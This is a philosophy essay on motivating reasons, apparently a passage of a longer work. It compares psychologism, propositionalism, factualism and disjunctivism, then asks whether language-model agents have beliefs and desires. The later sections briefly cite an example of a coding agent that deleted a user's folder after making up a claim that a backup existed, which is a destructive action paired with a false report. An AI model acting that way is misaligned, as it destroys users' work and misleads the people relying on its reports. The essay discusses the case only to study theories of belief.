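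People often explain actions by mentioning a belief, as in "She left because she believed that the concert had finished". Alvarez takes the fact that she believed this to be an explanatory reason, which explains why she left, while what motivated her was that the concert had finished. Mentioning the belief identifies the consideration that moved her and lets the speaker avoid vouching for it. A speaker can also change the verb to show whether she knew, suspected or deduced that the concert had finished.

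A defender of psychologism may answer that "She left because the concert had finished" is short for an explanation that mentions her belief. Alvarez leaves this open. Even if every full explanation of an action mentions a belief, it follows only that beliefs are always among the reasons that explain actions. We would need a further argument to show that beliefs are the reasons that motivate people.

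### What happens to desire

Davidson's primary reason also includes a pro-attitude, which non-psychologists have to account for. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, reports Dancy's conclusion that neither the state of desiring something nor the fact that one desires it is ever a motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this might work for Othello. His desire to kill Desdemona rests on the thought that she has been unfaithful, and that thought supplies his reason both for wanting to kill her and for doing it, so the desire doesn't add a further reason.

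This is less plausible for desires that don't rest on anything. Davidson's man with a yen to drink paint may have no thought in favour of drinking it. Non-psychologists can appeal to Warren Quinn's example of someone who is disposed to turn on a radio but sees nothing to be said for doing so. He doesn't seem to turn it on for a reason, yet he appears to have a desire by Smith's definition, which depends only on what a state tends to bring about. If Quinn is right, a state that plays the causal role of a desire is not enough for a motivating reason, and the agent must also see something in favour of the action. Davidson himself wrote that, from the agent's point of view, there was "something to be said for the action". A psychologist can accept this by requiring more of a pro-attitude than Smith does.

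### Psychologism and the rational agent

Cunningham (2021), in *The matter of motivating reasons*, suspects that much of this dispute is about words. He borrows a test from the philosopher David Chalmers, which is to ban the disputed expression and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. Suppose Cassidy intends to have dinner with an acquaintance because she promised to, though she doesn't feel like it. Without the words "her reason", both sides agree that certain mental states caused her intention and that in deliberating she treated her promise as counting in favour of going, so they seem to have nothing left to dispute.

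Cunningham finds something substantial behind psychologism by looking at how its defenders argue for it. If they start from error cases, they reason that a person who acts on a false belief can still act rationally, that acting rationally requires acting for a reason, and that only a mental state is available to be the reason. But why should acting rationally require a reason? One could say instead that the person's capacities are working properly in response to something that merely looks like a reason. To rule this out, he argues, psychologists must hold that

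- acting rationally is responding to whatever makes it the case that one rationally ought to act, and
- whatever one responds to in this way is one's reason.

Defenders of psychologism take reasons to be mental states, so they must say that a rational person responds to demands that arise from her own mental states. Cunningham thinks these could only be demands of coherence, such as the demand to intend the necessary means to an end one intends.

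He objects that rational life isn't like this. He argues that a person can respond to something as a demand only if she is aware of it and recognizes that it makes a demand on her, because otherwise she would have nothing to reason from. If Cassidy asks herself why she ought to go, she will think of her promise. It won't occur to her that she *believes* she promised, or that staying at home would be incoherent given her beliefs.

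Cunningham's other objection is ethical. Someone who visits a sick relative should be moved by the relative. On the view he attributes to defenders of psychologism, a rational visitor would also be moved by the thought that not going would be incoherent. Williams described a similar failing as having "one thought too many".

Cunningham's argument depends on the assumption that a rational person must be aware of whatever she responds to. Freitag would deny this, since he thinks that someone can give a reason without having her own belief in mind. The argument threatens Smith even less, because he doesn't think motivating reasons create any rational demand. It also doesn't affect Davidson's causal argument, which doesn't start from cases of error. Cunningham's argument doesn't favour non-psychologism in general either, because he raises a parallel objection to those who argue from error that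 a false proposition can be a reason. He says they too must credit the agent with an extra sense of obligation, based on what she believes whether or not it is true. His criticism therefore helps factualists and disjunctivists more than propositionalists.

### Deliberation and explanation

R. Jay Wallace criticised Dancy's *Practical Reality* in "Explanation, Deliberation, and Reasons", and Dancy replied in 2003. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Cunningham both count Wallace as a defender of psychologism, although Mantel cites him for using "motivating reason" to mean a consideration that motivates. One can hold both views by distinguishing deliberation from explanation. Dancy is right that Cassidy considers her promise when she deliberates. But when somebody else asks why she turned up, the promise is an explanation only if she was aware of it, so the explanation has to include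 her state of mind.

This challenges Dancy's assumption that the considerations a person acts on also explain her action. Alvarez doesn't need the assumption in every case, since she allows that a belief can explain an action without being the agent's reason. The drawback is that a person's motivating reason may not explain her action, although explaining actions was much of the point of talking about motivating reasons.

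Wiland favours a different account of action, the naïve action theory that Michael Thompson developed in *Life and Action* (2008). When the woman breaking eggs answers that she is making an omelette, she mentions neither a belief nor a desire, and her answer can be true even if the omelette never gets made. The theory fits the argument from deliberation fairly well, because a cook attends to the omelette and not to her wish for one.

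The theory also suggests a reply to Davidson about the person with two reasons to vacuum. Her reason depends on whether she is getting the housework done or annoying her neighbour. But the noise annoys the neighbour either way, so it seems to be her intention that settles whether she is annoying him on purpose. Her intention would then be the psychological element that Wiland finds in motivating reasons. Explanations that cite a larger project also come to an end. If someone asks the cook why she is making an omelette at all, she may have no larger project to mention. She might say that her guests are hungry, or that she feels like one, and philosophers can disagree about those answers just as they did about the umbrella.

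## What is the reason when the belief is false?

Ann mistakenly tells Sam that the café where they are meeting is on Beech Street. Sam sets off for Beech Street, and if asked why, he would say that the café is there. Non-psychologists agree that his reason is not his believing this. But what he believes is false, so they have to say whether it can be his reason and, if it can't, what he is acting on.

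The case comes from Hornsby (2007), *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons*. It is easier to judge than Othello's because Sam makes only one mistake. In Singh (2019), *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, a hiker called Koah meets a mountain lion and decides to fight it because mountain lions are dangerous. Koah is right that they are dangerous but wrong that this is a reason to fight one, which Singh calls a normative error. Alice takes allergy medication because she thinks she is having an allergic reaction. Having a reaction would be a good reason to take it, but she isn't having one, so she makes a factual error. Othello makes both kinds of error. Non-psychologists disagree mainly about factual errors.

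### False propositions as reasons

Propositionalists say that Sam's reason is the proposition that the café is on Beech Street, and that it can be his reason although it is false. On Singh's version, a proposition is the reason for which someone acts if

- she represents it as counting in favour of the action, and
- her representing it in this way explains, in the right way, why she acts.

Singh illustrates the second condition with Jordy, who knows that volunteering at a charity would help others and sees that this counts in favour of doing it, but volunteers only to impress someone he is attracted to. He represents both considerations as favouring the action, but only his thought about impressing someone explains it. The same condition could identify why Davidson's early-morning vacuumer acts, since he also has two considerations in mind. However, Singh doesn't say whether the explanation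 has to be causal, and Davidson would press for an answer.

One of Singh's arguments for this view is that people who are alike on the inside must have the same motivating reasons. Imagine two worlds in which you have the same experiences and reason in the same way to the same decisions, but in one of them a demon is systematically deceiving you. You know many things in the ordinary world that you don't know in the demon's world, because they are false there. Singh finds it obvious that your motivating reasons are the same in both. If so, the reasons can't be facts, since the facts differ, but they can be propositions, since you believe the same ones.

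Singh also accepts that people sometimes act for good reasons, and that good reasons are facts. To reconcile this with propositionalism, Singh assumes that facts are true propositions. Dancy can't make this assumption because he denies that facts are propositions, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as a propositionalist. More accurately, he holds that a motivating reason is a way the world could be, whether or not the world is that way.

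Peter Unger objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that it is inconsistent to say that a man's reason was that the store was going to close, and then to add that it wasn't going to close. If Unger is right, "his reason was that" is factive, like "he knew that", meaning that a sentence containing the phrase is true only if what follows the phrase is true. On his view, nobody can have a falsehood as their reason, just as nobody can know one.

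Alvarez supports the objection by comparing such sentences with a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" is a very odd thing to say, but "She believes that it is raining, but it isn't" is perfectly ordinary. "Her reason for the gift is that he needs money, although he doesn't" still sounds wrong, even though it is about somebody else, and the past tense helps only a little. So the problem can't just be a conflict between what the speaker says and what she believes.

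Propositionalists reply that "because" and "her reason was that" only normally commit a speaker to the truth of what follows. Singh borrows an example from Comesaña and McGrath's *Having False Reasons* (2014). In the right conversation, we can say that a woman went home because she had left the stove on, but that when she got there she found she hadn't. The example shows that speakers can use these words without endorsing what follows, but it is less clear that it shows the woman's reason was a false proposition. Storytellers often adopt a character's point of view and then drop it, as in "He knew he was going to win, but he came last", and nobody concludes that people can know falsehoods. Alvarez would treat the stove sentence similarly, since she allows that we can hear such sentences as conveying what the agent would have said. Both sides can explain how people talk, so usage alone won't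 settle the matter.

In the wording Dancy prefers in *Practical Reality*, Sam went to Beech Street because, as he believed, the café was there. The phrase "as he believed" shows that the speaker isn't vouching for the café's location, but it doesn't turn Sam's reason into a fact about his mind. This wording removes the apparent contradiction, but if what follows "because" explains the action, then a falsehood explains why Sam went. Dancy accepted this in 2000, but most philosophers reject it. For example, saying that a storm caused a power cut doesn't explain the power cut if there was no storm.

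Dancy has since withdrawn the claim that a falsehood can explain an action. In a 2014 paper he explains an action like Sam's by saying that Sam did it *for the reason that* the café was on Beech Street. He means this explanation to be true of Sam, even though the reason it mentions is false. Alvarez thinks this is hardly less paradoxical, because "for the reason that" sounds factive to her too.

Singh separates the reason from the explanation more sharply. Alice took the medication because she represented an allergic reaction as counting in favour of taking it. The fact that she represented it this way explains her action, and the false proposition is her reason. We have to mention that proposition to make her action intelligible, but it doesn't explain the action. When the agent isn't mistaken, the fact she acts on can explain the action as well. Someone who is late for work hurries because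 he realises he is late, and he realises it because he is late. Singh thus gives up, as Frei recommended, the assumption that a motivating reason must always explain the action. This seems to me the best way for a propositionalist to deal with false explanations, although Unger's complaint about the word "reason" remains.

Propositionalists also have to say that a person can have a reason when there isn't one. Comesaña and McGrath begin with the reverse case, in which someone is sitting in a building that has just caught fire and doesn't realize anything is wrong. There is a very good reason for her to leave, but she doesn't have it, so it makes no difference to whether she is rational to stay. Sam, by contrast, has a reason to go to Beech Street, although there is no reason for him to go there.

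This sounds strange, because we expect anything that a person has to exist. Comesaña and McGrath answer that there *is* a reason for Sam to go, in the weak sense that there is a consideration that supports his going, whether or not it obtains. Alvarez objects that anyone who says "there is a reason" is also saying that the consideration is a reason. One could also compare having a reason to having a fear. A child can have a fear of the ghost in the attic when there is no ghost. But defenders of psychologism will welcome this comparison, since a fear is a mental state.

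### Apparent reasons

Factualists say that Sam treats something as a reason when it isn't one. Alvarez calls it an apparent reason and compares it to a fake Vermeer, which is a painting that someone mistakes for a Vermeer, not an inferior kind of Vermeer. People believe both apparent and genuine reasons, but only the genuine ones are true.

Alvarez agrees with propositionalists about what moves Sam. She argues that a consideration can motivate someone even if it is false, as long as he believes it and it seems to him to speak in favour of what he does. A false consideration can't justify the action, however. She accepts the argument from error's premise that only the agent's believing can explain an action based on a false belief, but she avoids its conclusion, psychologism, because she distinguishes what explains an action from what motivates it.

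One might object that a false reason is still a reason, only a bad one. John Turri points out that a defective knife is still a knife, even if an annoyed cook says it's no knife at all. Alvarez replies that a falsehood is more like a forgery than a blunt knife, and supports this with a comparison to evidence. Suppose the police arrest a man because they believe he was seen near the scene of a crime, and it turns out that the person seen was somebody else. If that was all the police had, they have no evidence against him, rather than weak evidence. But it would be misleading to say that they arrested him "on no evidence", because this suggests that they picked him arbitrarily.

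Alvarez's remark about the police also helps with Singh's complaint that factualists must say Alice took her medication for no reason at all. "For no reason" suggests that she took it idly, as people drum their fingers on a table. A factualist can deny both that she took it idly and that she had a reason.

Singh also objects to an example in Alvarez's earlier work. Alvarez says that if I stab someone because I dislike his shoes, my dislike is no reason to stab him, rather than a bad one. Singh replies that this confuses motivating reasons with normative ones. If something has to favour an action to be a person's reason for it, then nobody ever acts for a bad reason, and Koah didn't have one for fighting the mountain lion. Singh adds that it would be ad hoc to say that only false beliefs fail to supply reasons. I think this second charge is too harsh. As Alvarez notes, my dislike of the shoes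 is a reason for other things, such as not buying a pair myself, whereas a falsehood, if Unger is right, isn't a reason for anything. So the factualist has a principle for treating the cases differently, though she would do better to drop the shoes example.

Hornsby rejects the factualist answer on other grounds. If Sam's belief is only a reason *why* he goes to Beech Street, she says, his going there is too much like the collapse of the flawed bridge in her example. The bridge had no reason to collapse, whereas even an onlooker who doesn't know where the café is can tell us what reason Sam has. Alvarez answers that we can explain behaviour the way we explain Sam's only in a creature that can act for reasons, real or apparent, and a bridge has neither kind of reason. She adds that the onlooker knows what moved Sam, but that this doesn't settle whether it was a reason.

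The most developed argument against factualism concerns rationality. It uses two drinkers like the ones in the argument from error, one with gin in his glass and the other with petrol. Alvarez reports the argument from Comesaña and McGrath, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The man with petrol is as rational in reaching for his glass as the man with gin.
2. Someone acts rationally only if he acts for reasons he has that make it reasonable to act that way.
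3. So the man with petrol acts for a reason that he has.
4. The reason he has is the same as the other man's, that his glass contains a gin and tonic.
5. So a person's reason can be something false.

Alvarez accepts that the two men are equally rational but rejects the second step. In her view, acting rationally requires real *or apparent* reasons that make the action reasonable. Both men believe that there is gin in the glass, which would be a reason to reach for it if it were true.

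This may seem to make rationality too easy, since a person who believes, against the evidence, that the earth is flat is consistent in denying that it is round but isn't being reasonable. Alvarez answers that the agent must also have arrived at her beliefs reasonably, and that the original principle needs the same addition. This seems right, and it leaves the argument from rationality without much force of its own. Someone who already thinks that false propositions can be reasons will find the second step natural, but a factualist doesn't need it.

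### Acting on knowledge and acting on mere belief

Beldan (2013), in *A Defence of Anti-Psychologism About Reasons*, argues that an agent's reasons are facts when she acts in the light of true beliefs, but are the beliefs themselves, understood as psychological states, when those beliefs are false. Beldan shares much of Dancy's outlook but thinks that Dancy cannot account for people who act on falsehoods.

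Singh has an effective counterexample to this mixed view. Rodrigo checks his aunt's flight, which is due at 5 p.m., and concludes that she will be ready to be picked up at about 5:30. A few seconds later the flight is rescheduled for 6 p.m., but Rodrigo has stopped checking. On the mixed view, his reason for believing that she will be ready at 5:30 has changed from a fact about the flight to a state of his mind, although nothing in his mind has changed.

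Singh uses the same case against factualists, who have to say that Rodrigo has gone from having a reason to having none. I don't think it works as well against them. Singh allows that a motivating reason can stop being a *good* reason without any change in the agent, because whether it is good depends partly on the world outside him. Alvarez could likewise say that something can stop being a reason at all without any change in the agent. What moves Rodrigo before and after the delay is the same, that the flight arrives at five, and only its truth has changed. The case refutes the claim that what moves him has changed, which Alvarez doesn't make.

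Philosophers also call Hornsby a disjunctivist, but they disagree about what she thinks a mistaken person's reason is. Singh treats her as holding a view of the mixed kind, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her with the propositionalists. Her own text supports the encyclopedia on this point. Like Hyman, she says that when a woman calls the police about a pursuer, the woman's reason is that someone is following her, not her believing it. She also says that Sam has a reason for going to Beech Street although his belief is false. So on her view, a mistaken person's reason is still what they believe. She doesn't say that this is an abstract object called a proposition, and she tries to avoid such commitments by speaking only of what people believe.

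Hornsby's disjunction is about acting, not about what reasons are made of. Suppose that someone does something because she believes that *p*. According to Hornsby, there are two possibilities:

- She acts because she *knows* that *p*, in which case she acts because *p*, and the fact itself is a reason she has.
- She acts because she *merely believes* that *p*, meaning that she believes it without knowing it.

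Hornsby illustrates the difference with two versions of a case. Maja has read a notice about a child's lost rabbit. In one version she sees a rabbit and runs towards it. In the other she hallucinates a rabbit and runs in the same direction. In both versions we can say that she runs because she believes a rabbit is there. When the rabbit is real, we can also say that she runs because it is there, so the first explanation is true but incomplete.

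According to Williams's principle, the truth of a belief can't change the form of explanation appropriate to an action. Hornsby can accept that one form of explanation covers both versions of the case and deny that it is the only one, or the more basic one. In her view, we understand the hallucinating Maja through our understanding of someone who responds to a real rabbit. If we had no idea what it is for a fact to count in favour of doing something, learning what somebody believed wouldn't help us understand their action. Defenders of psychologism would reverse this order, starting with the belief and adding that it is sometimes true.

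They might also say that whether Maja knows is a separate question, which doesn't matter if we only want to explain why she runs. Hornsby replies that if Sam really is heading for Beech Street because Ann is there, he wouldn't be doing *that* unless he knew she was there. Her opponents can grant this, but say that Sam would move in the same way because of the same thought whether or not he knew, and that "because Ann is there" only adds information about how the thought is connected with the world. The disagreement is then about whether this connection is part of what we explain when we explain an action.

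According to Singh, Dancy also replied to Hornsby that if the *explanation* of an action differs depending on whether the agent is mistaken, that doesn't suggest that the agent's *reason* differs. As far as I can see, Hornsby can agree, because Maja believes the same thing in both versions.

### The evidence that misled the agent

A factualist might look for Sam's reason among the things he is right about. Ann did tell him that the café was on Beech Street, so perhaps his reason was that she told him so. The man with petrol in his glass could give as his reason that the bartender called the drink a gin and tonic and that it looked like one. Othello could mention what Iago told him.

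Alvarez considers this as a reply to the argument about rationality. If rational action does require real reasons, these facts supply them. Comesaña and McGrath object that the man with gin would then have an extra reason, the fact that his glass contains gin, and so would be more rational than the other man. Alvarez doubts that this follows, and I agree with her. Someone with six good reasons to visit a friend isn't less rational in going than someone with seven.

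A more serious problem is that misleading evidence usually supports a belief, and only the belief seems to support the action. Iago's report gave Othello grounds for thinking that Desdemona was unfaithful, but the consideration that seemed to him to demand her death was still her supposed infidelity, not the report. Sam's case is less clear, because he might well say that he is going to Beech Street because Ann told him to meet her there.

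Othello's discovery at the end of the play is also awkward for this proposal. He learns that what moved him was false, but it is still a fact that Iago told him what he did. If that fact had been his reason, he would not have found that his reason was false. A defender could answer that a report counts for nothing once we know the speaker lied, which would explain why Othello no longer thinks he had a good reason. But it doesn't explain why he thinks he was wrong about Desdemona in acting as he did.

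Some mistakes also don't rest on evidence of this kind. Alice's belief about her allergic reaction is unreasonable, and Singh mentions nothing that supports it. When Maja hallucinates a rabbit, perhaps the nearest truth is that she seems to see one, which is a fact about her mind. If we say that this fact is her reason, we return to the version of psychologism on which reasons are psychological facts, and we must explain why she is chasing a rabbit instead of investigating her eyesight.

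The proposal does fit people who haven't made up their minds. Imagine a driver who sees a sign saying that the bridge is closed. She suspects that the sign is out of date, but she turns round anyway to be safe. Her reason is that the sign says the bridge is closed, and that is a real reason even if the bridge is open. This doesn't help with Sam, who has no doubt about where the café is.

### Must the agent know?

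Acting on a fact may take more than a true belief. John Hyman, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, imagines someone who bets heavily on a horse, Pegasus, because of a hunch that it will win the Grand National. Pegasus wins. Hyman says the gambler just got lucky and wasn't guided by the fact that Pegasus would win, and he concludes that a fact can guide only someone who knows it.

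The encyclopedia's next example shows that someone with good grounds for a belief can fail as the gambler did, so his lack of grounds doesn't explain his failure. A woman glances at a clock, sees that it shows five o'clock, and leaves for an appointment. The clock has stopped, but it happens to be five o'clock. Her belief is true, and she has good grounds for it. Still, the fact that it is five doesn't guide her, because she would have left after that glance whatever the time was. The example adapts Edmund Gettier's famous argument that a true belief with good grounds can fall short of knowledge.

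Hornsby uses a skater called Edmund to make the same point. A friend who is normally reliable tells Edmund that the ice in the middle of a pond is thin, so he keeps to the edge. The friend has no idea what the ice is like and only wants to keep Edmund away from the middle. As it happens, the ice is thin. Hornsby's argument is then:

1. Edmund keeps to the edge because he believes that the ice is thin.
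2. The ice is thin, and this is a reason for him to keep to the edge.
3. Nevertheless, he doesn't keep to the edge because the ice is thin.
4. So a person can act on a true belief in something that is a good reason for the action, without acting for that reason.
5. What Edmund lacks is knowledge, so acting for the reason that *p* requires knowing that *p*.

The fourth step is convincing. The fifth is an inference to the best explanation, and Dustin Locke offers a different explanation. He imagines a man driving through countryside full of barn façades. By chance, the man is looking at the one real barn, and he drives towards it. Many philosophers think he doesn't know it is a barn, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. Locke argues that the fact that it is a barn may still guide him.

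In *Knowledge, Explanation, and Motivating Reasons*, Locke proposes that what matters is an appropriate explanatory connection between the fact and the action. This accounts for these cases fairly well. The barn itself explains why the driver believes it's a barn and heads for it. The thinness of the ice doesn't explain why Edmund believes it's thin, since his friend would have said the same about thick ice. Nor does its being five o'clock explain why the stopped clock shows five.

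Defenders of the knowledge requirement can reply that the driver does know, since he is looking at a real barn in good light, or that the barn doesn't guide him in the relevant sense. *Knowledgeably responding to reasons* defends Hornsby against Locke and Nick Hughes, who separately offered similar examples. It denies that such examples produce the intuitions they need, and argues that even if they did, the requirement could be saved.

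Locke's proposal also has difficulty with facts about the future. Suppose a woman packs an umbrella because it will rain this afternoon, and she knows this from a good forecast. The afternoon's rain doesn't explain why she believes in the morning that it will rain. The state of the atmosphere explains both the rain and her belief. So the proposal must allow a fact and a belief to be connected through a common source, and it must then say which common sources are good enough. Choosing those that provide knowledge would concede much of what Hornsby wanted. I think the barn case is too contested to refute the knowledge requirement, but Edmund's case doesn't establish it either, because it is too easily explained in other ways.

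If the requirement is correct, factualists have to change their account of apparent reasons. Alvarez acknowledges in a note that if Hyman is right, a motivating reason would have to be something the agent knows. Edmund would then be acting on a merely apparent reason even though his belief is true, and the comparison with a forgery would need some adjustment. For Hornsby, Edmund and Sam both act on mere belief, although only Sam is mistaken.

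### What was Othello's reason?

Othello didn't know that Desdemona had been unfaithful, because she hadn't been, so the knowledge requirement makes no difference in his case. The table compares the answers from Singh's version of propositionalism, Alvarez's version of factualism, Hornsby's version of disjunctivism and Beldan's mixed view.

| View | Othello's motivating reason | What explains the killing |
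|---|---|---|
| Psychologism (reasons are mental states) | His believing that Desdemona had been unfaithful, together with a desire, such as the desire to defend his honour | The same belief and desire, which caused it |
| Psychologism (reasons are facts about the mind) | The fact that he believed she had been unfaithful | The same fact |
| Propositionalism | That she had been unfaithful, which is false | His representing her infidelity as counting in favour of killing her |
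| Factualism | None; he acted on an apparent reason, that she had been unfaithful | The fact that he believed it |
| Factualism with the fallback to true evidence | A true fact that misled him, such as that Iago told him she had been unfaithful | That fact, through what it led him to believe |
| Disjunctivism | That she had been unfaithful, which he merely believed; he had a reason, but there was no reason for him to kill her | That he merely believed it |
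| Mixed view | His state of believing it, because the belief was false | The same state |

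## Does a language model have beliefs and desires that could be its reasons?

If psychologism is true, the agent that deleted the folder had a motivating reason only if it was in the right mental states, which on Davidson's definition are a belief and a pro-attitude. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot be in such states. Their paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, is about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They argue that even if such a weapon always made the right decision, it could not make it for the right reasons, because it could not act for reasons at all. They consider two models of acting for a reason:

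- a belief-desire model like Davidson's, on which a suitable belief and desire have to produce the action, and
- a model on which the agent has to take some consideration to be a reason for what it does.

In their view, a machine fails both tests. A non-psychologist could accept the second model, because what an agent takes to be a reason need not be a mental state. But taking something to be a reason is a state of the agent, so a machine needs something like a mind on either model.

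Their premise is easy to accept for a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. It is less obvious for the coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, which break a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such a system thinks the error is in one file and wants the tests to pass. Whether this is literally true depends on what beliefs and desires are, and philosophers have several theories of them. Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main theories and ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act.

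### Representing the world

In Goldstein and Levinstein's sense, a representation is an internal state that is true if the world is one way and false if it is another. The candidates they consider are a model's *activations*, the temporary patterns of numbers inside the network while it processes a text. So the sentence about the backup is not a candidate, but the activations that produced it are.

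They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. Their main example for the first two is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists contained only strings such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board, but the model learned to continue them with mostly legal moves.

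One condition is that the internal states carry information about the world. The researchers tested for this with a *probe*, a small separate program trained to predict some feature from the model's activations. Their probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and were wrong 1.7% of the time.

The states must also affect what the system does. The probes' success doesn't establish this, because a powerful probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules, and work out the board even if the model never represented it. So the researchers edited the activations to correspond to a different board. The model's next moves changed to fit the edited board, which shows that it was using the board information in its activations.

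The remaining conditions are harder to test:

- The states should combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, found it putting together separately stored facts to answer a question. When it wrote verse, it activated possible rhymes before it wrote the line that led up to them.
- The structure of the states should mirror the structure of what they represent. GPT-3, a text-only model, saw examples of north and east in grids of numbers, and could then label south and west correctly.
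- Some process of selection should have produced the states because they track the world, as evolution produced the states with which toads detect flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process, since it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors.

The last point is the most open to doubt. Training mostly rewards a model for predicting text, so one could argue that its states have the function of tracking words, not the things the words are about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world is an efficient way to predict what people write about it. For example, representing some physics would help a model continue a physics textbook.

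Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence against the view that language models have internal representations. Some researchers think the Othello model picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, and models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the representations exist here but depend heavily on context. They accept that the conditions for representation come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to some extent. Language models meet them to a greater extent, but there may be no exact point at which a system counts as representing anything.

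### Shanahan's warning

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (December 2022), Shanahan warns researchers against using words such as "knows" and "believes" loosely. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asking BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Alice might say that both knew, but Shanahan thinks the word would mean something different in each case.

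Shanahan separates the bare model from the system around it. The bare model predicts how a sequence of words is likely to continue. It may register that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*. The whole system, BOT, is at least the sort of thing that could have beliefs, but Shanahan argues that it doesn't have them either. It cannot check a sentence as people can, by going to look, consulting a map or arguing with a friend, so it cannot use the words "true" and "false" in the ways that we do.

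In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply to sceptics who argue that a language model is "just" a text predictor. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is *just* a basketball player, and a van Gogh is valuable although it consists of pigment in oil. Shanahan's remarks about the bare model somewhat resemble the sceptics' argument, but he considers the possibility that, in learning to predict text, a model has developed mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He answers that no such mechanism could be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true, because the model has no access to anything outside the words.

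The Othello experiment answers this only in part. The model's activations track the state of the board, not merely which words are likely. But a list of moves completely determines an Othello board, so the model's input contained everything it needed, whereas no text determines whether a user's folder has a backup. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text can still connect a model to things outside it, because cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model's activations. A representation can be about something the system has no contact with. A barometer, for example, represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading (a fall in pressure causes both).

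Agents also have more contact with the world than BOT. Shanahan left open whether a system built on a language model could ever have beliefs, but wrote that it would have to be more than a simple conversational agent to meet external standards of truth. An agent with access to a computer can check a claim by listing the backups or reading an error message, and can change its plan in response, though these checks fall well short of what Alice and Bob share. The agent that deleted the folder could have looked for a backup and didn't, but people who have beliefs often fail to check them too.

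Cappelen and Dever also argue that poor performance does not show that a system lacks a mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. If they are right, an agent's invention of a backup is not evidence that it has no beliefs, nor is it evidence that it believed the backup existed. A system could have many beliefs and still produce a particular sentence without believing it, which is one way to understand some hallucinations.

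### From representing to believing

Believing something takes more than representing it. Othello is jealous because he believes that Desdemona is unfaithful. Iago also represents her as unfaithful, since he has the thought and puts it into words, but he doesn't believe it. A person can also suppose, imagine or fear that something is so without believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in a note that a system with beliefs might have to mark some of its representations as true and rely on this mark when it decides what to write. Some researchers claim to have found an internal distinction between true and false statements in language models. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that these studies are flawed and that the evidence for belief is still inconclusive.

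A theory could avoid looking for an internal mark of belief by defining belief in terms of what the believer does. According to Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Neither definition can be applied without the other. Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, similarly hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adopts much of Dennett's approach but notes that it can make agency seem to depend on the observer.

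The deletion of the folder does not by itself settle whether the agent believed there was a backup. If the agent wanted to free space without losing any of the user's work, deleting the folder would satisfy this desire only if there was a backup, so the agent presumably believed there was one. But if it only wanted to free space, deleting the folder satisfied its desire whether or not there was a backup, and the deletion is no evidence that it had any belief about a backup. To choose between these interpretations, an interpreter would have to know what the agent does in other circumstances. If it still deletes the folder after a command shows that no backup exists, the second interpretation looks better.

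Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, are more confident that some systems have beliefs and desires. They discuss agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a memory stream, a file of sentences recording what it observed and planned. A program selected important sentences from the file and gave them to a language model, which planned the agent's next day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

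In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view, the agent believes something by having a sentence with that content in its memory stream, and desires something by having a sentence there such as "You desire that…". These sentences count as beliefs and desires because of how the program uses them. The two philosophers conclude that agents of this kind have beliefs and desires on every viable theory that treats these as dispositions to act and think and does not require conscious experience.

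Applied to the folder example, their proposal would make the sentence "this folder has already been backed up" a good candidate for a belief, since the harness fed it back to the model before the deletion. This would help a defender of psychologism. However, Smallville's designers gave the stored sentences a definite role in planning, whereas in a loop such as Codex's, the model's own reasoning is only one part of a long prompt, and any part may or may not influence the next step. A sentence in the prompt that has no effect on later behaviour would not be a belief on any theory.

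Another challenge draws on Grace Helton's argument that a believer must be able to change her mind in response to strong contrary evidence. A language model may seem unable to do this because its weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model often changes its answers when new information appears in the prompt, and that people also forget things. They distinguish *dispositional* states, which would be stored in the weights, from *occurrent* ones, which would be activations during a particular use. On Helton's principle, a model could have occurrent beliefs, which respond to evidence, even if nothing in its weights counted as a belief. An occurrent belief would be enough for psychologism, since the agent needs to believe there is a backup only at the moment it deletes the folder.

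Some theories make it much harder for a language model to have beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his view a system without consciousness could at most be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that feels nothing would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could be moved by duty without feeling any pleasure, and that we could know visiting aliens had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious. Smith's theory also supports their position on desire, since it defines desire by its effects.

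### Where is the desire?

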